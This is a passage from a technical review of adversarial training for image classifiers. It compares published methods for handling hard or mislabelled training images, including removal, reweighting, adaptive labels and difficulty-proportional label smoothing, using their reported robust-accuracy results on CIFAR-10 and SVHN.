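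The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training, could also matter more than removing the samples. In *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an 18-layer network's robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 50.7% at its best checkpoint to 41.4% at its last. The 2023 paper doesn't say which checkpoint it tested, and PGD is the only attack it names.

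On SVHN, the effects look much larger. Removing 300 images raised robust accuracy from 83.21% to 88.51%, but removing 600 lowered it to 78.48%. These figures are suspiciously high, since a larger network that Lee and colleagues trained on SVHN at the same epsilon reached 52.88% under PGD and 35.20% under a stronger attack. The PGD attack in the 2023 paper may therefore have missed many adversarial examples, in which case the differences between its SVHN results are weak evidence of differences in true robustness.

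The "online" version, which chooses the 100 lowest-scoring images again in each epoch and leaves them out, reached 49.66% on CIFAR-10. Two of the three other variants of adversarial training in the paper's comparison scored higher than both versions of removal, at 50.27% and 51.12%.

### Removing thousands of images

Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set. They measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), which adapts its random starting points and stops attacking images that it is unlikely to make the model misclassify.

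| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Both reduced training sets contain 40,000 images, so the difference in results must come from which images are missing. This makes the experiment much better evidence than the 2023 results. Out of 10,000 test images, the network trained without the hardest images classified 156 more correctly under attack, but 249 fewer correctly without an attack.

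Removing the hardest 10% of images produced the same pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (another collection of photographs in ten classes), with both PGD training and TRADES. In all eight comparisons, robust accuracy under A³ rose, by between 0.03 and 5.67 points, and clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56%.

Under a PGD attack, the same CIFAR-10 network appeared slightly less robust after removal (56.18%, down from 56.44%). The result for TRADES also changed direction, from a gain of 0.56 points under A³ to a loss of 0.42 under PGD. When an effect is this small, a PGD test alone may not show whether removal helped or hurt.

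The effect of removing hard images also depends on the size of the perturbation ball. At an epsilon of 4/255, removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy under A³ by 0.68 points with PGD training but lowered it by 0.18 with TRADES. At 2/255, it lowered robust accuracy with both methods, by 0.34 and 0.60 points. Hard images therefore seem worth removing only when the ball is large, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues' argument predicts.

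### Why the best counts differ twentyfold

The best number of images to remove was 500 in the 2023 study and 10,000 in the later one. These numbers differ partly because each team searched a different range. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed at most 600 images, so they could not have found an optimum in the thousands. Lee and colleagues removed up to 35% of the training set and found that robust accuracy began to decline after 20%.

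When hard images are removed probably matters too. In the 2023 "offline" method, the network never sees the removed images. Lee and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images for about 100 epochs, then removed the hard ones just as the learning rate fell and the network would have begun to memorise them. Their network could therefore learn something from every image before the removal. Removing 10,000 images from the start might well be much more harmful.

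They also used a wider network, which has more capacity to memorise, and ranked images by accumulated mistakes instead of a held-out probability. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so neither count is a good guide for another network or dataset. Lee and colleagues found that the best count changed with epsilon even when everything else was fixed.

If the 500 images with the lowest CCSP included all of CIFAR-10's estimated 270 wrong training labels, about half of the removed labels would be wrong. Among 10,000 images, at least 96% would have correct labels. Most of the images Lee and colleagues removed were therefore ambiguous or unusual, and removing wrong labels cannot alone explain the gain.

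### Images that no classifier could get right

In Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, an image is too hard when even the best possible classifier would have to get it wrong. This depends only on whether the balls around images of different classes overlap. If q_u and q_v are the probabilities of classifying two images with overlapping balls correctly under attack, then

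q_u + q_v ≤ 1

When the balls around two differently labelled images overlap, the classifier can always get one of them right, or each of them half the time. Dai and colleagues collect such constraints for every group of overlapping balls, then use linear programming to find the highest average probability of a correct classification that satisfies them all. One minus this average is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the training set.

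With balls defined by total (L2) distance, the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10 is zero at radii of 1 and 2, and the radius in common use is only about 0.5. A rule that removes images with unavoidable errors would therefore remove nothing at these sizes. Dai and colleagues tried leaving out such images to help training converge, but that experiment only makes sense at larger radii, and it tests a different kind of hardness from the one in the removal studies above.

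Their other results suggest that the difficulty comes mostly from training. They trained a 28-layer network with TRADES to separate airplanes, birds and ships, using 1,000 images of each. At a radius where the best possible error was close to zero, the network's error was about 0.6, hardly better than the 0.67 of a random guess. They suggest that the network may be unable to represent a better classifier, or that the optimisation fails to find it. A network can therefore fail on an image whose ball conflicts with no other, and removing that image hides the weakness but does not fix it.

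### Giving hard images smaller balls

If the perturbation ball around a hard image causes the harm, shrinking the ball should be enough, and the image can be kept. Instance-adaptive and customised adversarial training both do this. As Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe them, they enlarge the ball around each training image until the perturbed image is misclassified, so images closer to the decision boundary get smaller balls. Liu and colleagues checked the instance-adaptive method and found that the radius was closely related to difficulty, with smaller balls around harder images.

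If a cat is labelled "dog" but the network still classifies it as a cat, the image counts as misclassified before any attack. Its radius therefore stays at zero, and the network trains on the wrong label only for the unperturbed image. If the network later memorises the label, the radius can start to grow. The method therefore delays fitting the wrong label throughout the ball around the image, but may not prevent it. A correctly labelled hairless cat that the network misclassifies is handled the same way. Its label stays in the training set, but this does little to protect similar cats from attack.

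Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the 100 lowest-scoring images in each epoch have no ball. The following table compares this with leaving those images out.

| Treatment of 100 images per epoch | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ball | 84.30% | 48.42% | 92.27% | 83.21% |
| No perturbation | 84.58% | 48.44% | 93.73% | 88.58% |
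| Removal | 84.03% | 49.66% | 92.78% | 88.28% |

On SVHN, training on the hard images unperturbed helped as much as removing them, as expected if the perturbation ball causes the harm. On CIFAR-10, leaving them unperturbed made no difference to robustness, which the researchers attribute to poor images. But the CIFAR-10 gap between removal and unperturbed training is 1.22 points, which is small enough to be chance, and the SVHN figures have the problems described above. Wang, Ye and colleagues provide better support for the CIFAR-10 result. They used smaller balls around near-boundary images, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 again barely changed.

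### More weight or less

Methods that change the weight of each image disagree about the direction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite MART, or misclassification-aware adversarial training, as a method that works by giving misclassified images a lower weight. MART's loss includes a consistency term:

KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's probabilities for the attacked image x′ differ from those for the clean image x. The second factor is 0.01 for an easy image whose label has a probability of 0.99. It rises to 0.55 for the blurred animal, whose label has a probability of 0.45, and to 0.98 for a cat labelled "dog" when that label has a probability of 0.02. This term therefore gives misclassified images more weight, the opposite of the 2023 description.

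In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues also class MART among the methods that strengthen robustness learning on hard images, and report that it makes robust overfitting worse. So MART does not support the claim that successful methods work by limiting the influence of hard samples. However, the extra weight it gives hard images doesn't push the network towards a wrong label, because the KL term, like the one in TRADES, compares only the network's own predictions.

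Geometry-aware reweighting also favours hard images. It counts the PGD steps needed to fool the network on each image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. Its reported gains did not last because, according to Liu and colleagues, later work broke the resulting models with attacks adapted to them. They take this failure as support for their view that networks should avoid fitting hard images. The support is weak, because the method may have failed for reasons other than giving hard images more weight.

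MART's advantage over ordinary PGD training also shrinks under a stronger attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests, MART scored 59.05% under the PGD attack, a lead of 2.6 points, but 52.19% under A³, a lead of only 0.4 points.

Liu and colleagues tried the opposite weighting. They made each image's weight proportional to p, the probability of its recorded label under attack. With the weight held fixed, an image's pull on the labelled class's score changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p), up to a constant:

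| Image | p | Unweighted pull | Weighted pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Evenly balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Weighting reduces the mislabelled image's pull from almost five times that of the easy image to about a third of it. But the image at 0.50 now has the strongest pull, so this method does little to stop a network from fitting images for which its predictions are uncertain.

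They tested the weights in a fast form of adversarial training, which stores each image's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from it. With the weights, a wide 34-layer network reached 46.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% for a baseline taken from RobustBench rather than their own run. Another network, fine-tuned for five epochs on additional data with both the weights and a consistency term, reached 56.99%, compared with 55.49% for standard adversarial training. They introduced the weights and the consistency term at the same time, so the second result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

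### Separating the label from the ball

Ge and colleagues looked at which part of the loss does the damage. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose loss for each image can be written as

λ_acc · CE( p(x), y ) + λ_rob · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, so λ_acc controls how strongly the network learns the recorded label. λ_rob controls the strength of the consistency term, which extends the prediction to the rest of the ball. By default, λ_acc is 1 and λ_rob is 6. Ge and colleagues ranked images by a running average of the labelled class's probability under attack, then changed the weights for the hardest or the easiest 30% after the first cut in the learning rate.

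Raising λ_acc to 1.5 on the hardest images improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but caused a large drop in clean accuracy. The same changes on the easiest images had much less effect, probably because the network had already learned them. These results are direct evidence that how strongly a network is trained to fit the labels of hard images affects robust overfitting. They are also consistent with the drop in clean accuracy that Lee and colleagues saw when they removed such images.

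Ge and colleagues found a different effect when they changed λ_rob. Lowering it from 6 to 4 on the hardest images improved clean accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on the easiest. Raising it was most worthwhile on the easiest images. They therefore give each image its own λ_rob, which increases steadily from the hardest image to the easiest, and report less robust overfitting and a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

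In these two results, weakening the ball around hard images mostly helped clean accuracy, while the weight on the clean label drove the overfitting. This makes it less clear that the ball causes the overfitting. The clean-label and consistency terms work together, though, because the consistency term spreads any label the network learns for the clean image through the ball.

### Labels that follow the network's predictions

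Self-adaptive training replaces each fixed label with a target that drifts towards the network's own predictions. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the target t for an image is

t = β · y + (1 − β) · t̃, where t̃ ← ρ · t̃ + (1 − ρ) · p(x′)

Here y is the recorded label, p(x′) is the network's prediction under attack, and t̃ is a running average that the algorithm updates once per epoch. Suppose t̃ starts as the label "dog", ρ is 0.9, and the network keeps predicting 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. After ten epochs, t̃ is about 0.59 for cat and 0.41 for dog. If β is zero, the network now trains towards "cat", but if β is 0.5, the target is still 0.71 for dog.

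Liu and colleagues found that, in self-adaptive training, networks' predictions matched the adaptive targets of hard images much more often than the recorded labels, while for easy images there was little difference. In their fast-training experiments, using adaptive targets brought a much larger gain than weighting the samples, and reached 51.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This roughly matched the strongest earlier fast method in about a quarter of the training time. A smaller β reduced the gap between training and test accuracy.

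Self-guided label refinement, which Yu and colleagues propose, uses a similar target:

target = r · p̃_t + (1 − r) · y, where p̃_t = α · p̃_{t−1} + (1 − α) · [ μ · p(x) + (1 − μ) · p(x′) ]

The running average p̃ includes predictions for both the clean and the attacked image, and r sets the weight given to this average. The following table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

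| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with recorded labels | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| The same with uniform label smoothing | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| The same with self-guided labels | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.6% | 49.9% |

Self-guided labels improved the final checkpoint by 10 points, but early stopping alone would have recovered 7.5 of those. Compared with an early-stopped network, self-guided labels gained 3.5 points, while uniform label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every label to the other classes, gained only 0.7.

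Adversarial weight perturbation did nearly as well as self-guided labels. It trains the network to keep a low loss when its parameters change slightly, and it treats hard and easy images alike. A remedy for robust overfitting therefore doesn't need to identify hard samples, though this one may still make them harder to memorise.

Yu and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the recorded labels eventually fitted nearly all of them. With self-guided labels, training accuracy stayed below about 60%, the share of labels left unchanged, and test accuracy kept rising. So the method can stop a network from memorising wrong labels when there are very many of them.

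The method may not correct the few wrong labels in the original dataset. Suppose the running average for a cat labelled "dog" is 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for dog. If r is 0.2, the target is 0.18 for cat and 0.81 for dog, which weakens the wrong label but doesn't reverse it. "Cat" becomes the larger of the two only when r exceeds about 0.54, and the settings that worked best were lower than that. When Yu and colleagues raised r from 0.2 to 0.6, clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.5% and robust accuracy from 54.9% to 52.7%.

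### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit of removal without having to choose a cut-off. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, counts each image's mistakes during the first 90 epochs and rescales the counts so that the easiest image has s = 0 and the hardest has s = 1. The probability assigned to the recorded class is then

λ_i = 1 − (1 − λ) · s_i

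and the other classes share the remainder equally. The researcher chooses λ, the value for the hardest image.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the easiest image has no mistakes, the hardest has 90, and a third has 63. For the third image, s is 63/90 = 0.7 and the smoothing factor is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. Its target is 0.65 for the recorded class and about 0.04 for each of the other nine. Training therefore raises the network's probability for the recorded class only as far as 0.65, rather than towards 1 as it would with the original label.

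Lee and colleagues prove, in an extended version of their linear model, that the best smoothing factor for each image is proportional to the strength of the feature it shares with ordinary images. Nobody can measure that strength in a photograph, so the method uses mistakes as a substitute. The theorem supports smoothing hard images more, but it doesn't justify the method's particular formula.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for PGD training at an epsilon of 8/255.

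| Method | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Robust (A³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| Difficulty-proportional smoothing | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

Lee and colleagues compared smoothing concentrated on hard images with uniform smoothing of the same average amount. Concentrated smoothing raised robust accuracy under A³ by 2.23 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while uniform smoothing raised it by 0.19 points. The comparison is one of the best controlled in any of these studies, because the two methods differ only in which images get the smoothing. In a separate experiment, smoothing only the easiest images lowered robust accuracy.

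The method also worked with other measures of difficulty, including the loss, EL2N and the consistency score, though counting mistakes gave the best results. It helped less when added to other defences. With adversarial weight perturbation, for example, robust accuracy under A³ rose only from 55.54% to 56.09%, possibly because the two methods solve part of the same problem.

The results at smaller epsilons are harder to reconcile with the idea that large balls make hard samples harmful. Smoothing raised robust accuracy under A³ by 2.05 points at 4/255 and 1.47 at 2/255. The gain in points shrinks with the ball, but there are also fewer errors left to correct. Smoothing removed 4.6% of the robust errors at 8/255, 7.3% at 4/255 and 8.7% at 2/255. On this measure, regularising hard images helps more when the balls are small, which is the reverse of the pattern for removal.

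Models trained with softer labels also need to be tested against a strong attack, because a weaker one can overstate their robustness. On SVHN, difficulty-proportional smoothing raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under the stronger A³ attack. PGD may overstate the gain because softer targets flatten the loss around each image, which makes the gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples.

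### Which remedy suits which image

The table shows what each remedy would probably do to three kinds of image.

| Remedy | Cat labelled "dog" | Blurred animal | Hairless cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Discards the wrong label | Discards a debatable label | Discards a useful example |
| Smaller ball | Keeps the wrong label at one point | Avoids labelling doubtful neighbours | Keeps the example but protects it less |
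| Lower weight | Weakens the wrong label | Changes little if p is near 0.5 | Weakens a correct label |
| Network's own predictions | Weakens the label, or corrects it if r is high | May approach the split human vote | May shift the label to a wrong class |
| Difficulty-proportional smoothing | Lowers confidence in "dog" | Lowers confidence but spreads it evenly | Lowers confidence but keeps "cat" on top |

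Removal suits out-of-class images and label errors that nobody can correct. Smoothing is safer when it is unclear why an image is hard, because the recorded class keeps the highest probability as long as λ is above 0.1, so a correct label on a rare image is not lost. For an ambiguous image, human votes would be better than uniform smoothing or a network's predictions. Uniform smoothing gives ship as much probability as horse when the real doubt is between deer and horse, and a network's predictions may not match what people see.

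If the long-tail argument is right, removing rare, correctly labelled images should do most harm to accuracy on test images that resemble them. When Lee and colleagues removed 10,000 images, clean accuracy fell by 2.49 points, but this overall figure doesn't show which test images were affected. The loss might be spread evenly across the ten classes, or two classes might each have lost about 12 points while the other eight lost nothing.

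Azizmalayeri and colleagues rank all training images together, so some classes may well lose more images than others. If cats are harder than automobiles, a single cut-off removes more cats. Removing 2,500 cats and 200 automobiles, for example, would leave 2,500 cats and 4,800 automobiles, so the network would train on fewer examples of the harder class. Removing the same share of each class, as Liu and colleagues did when they chose their easy and hard subsets, would keep the classes balanced. However, it would also remove some automobiles that are easier than the cats it keeps, and hairless cats would still be among the first cats removed.
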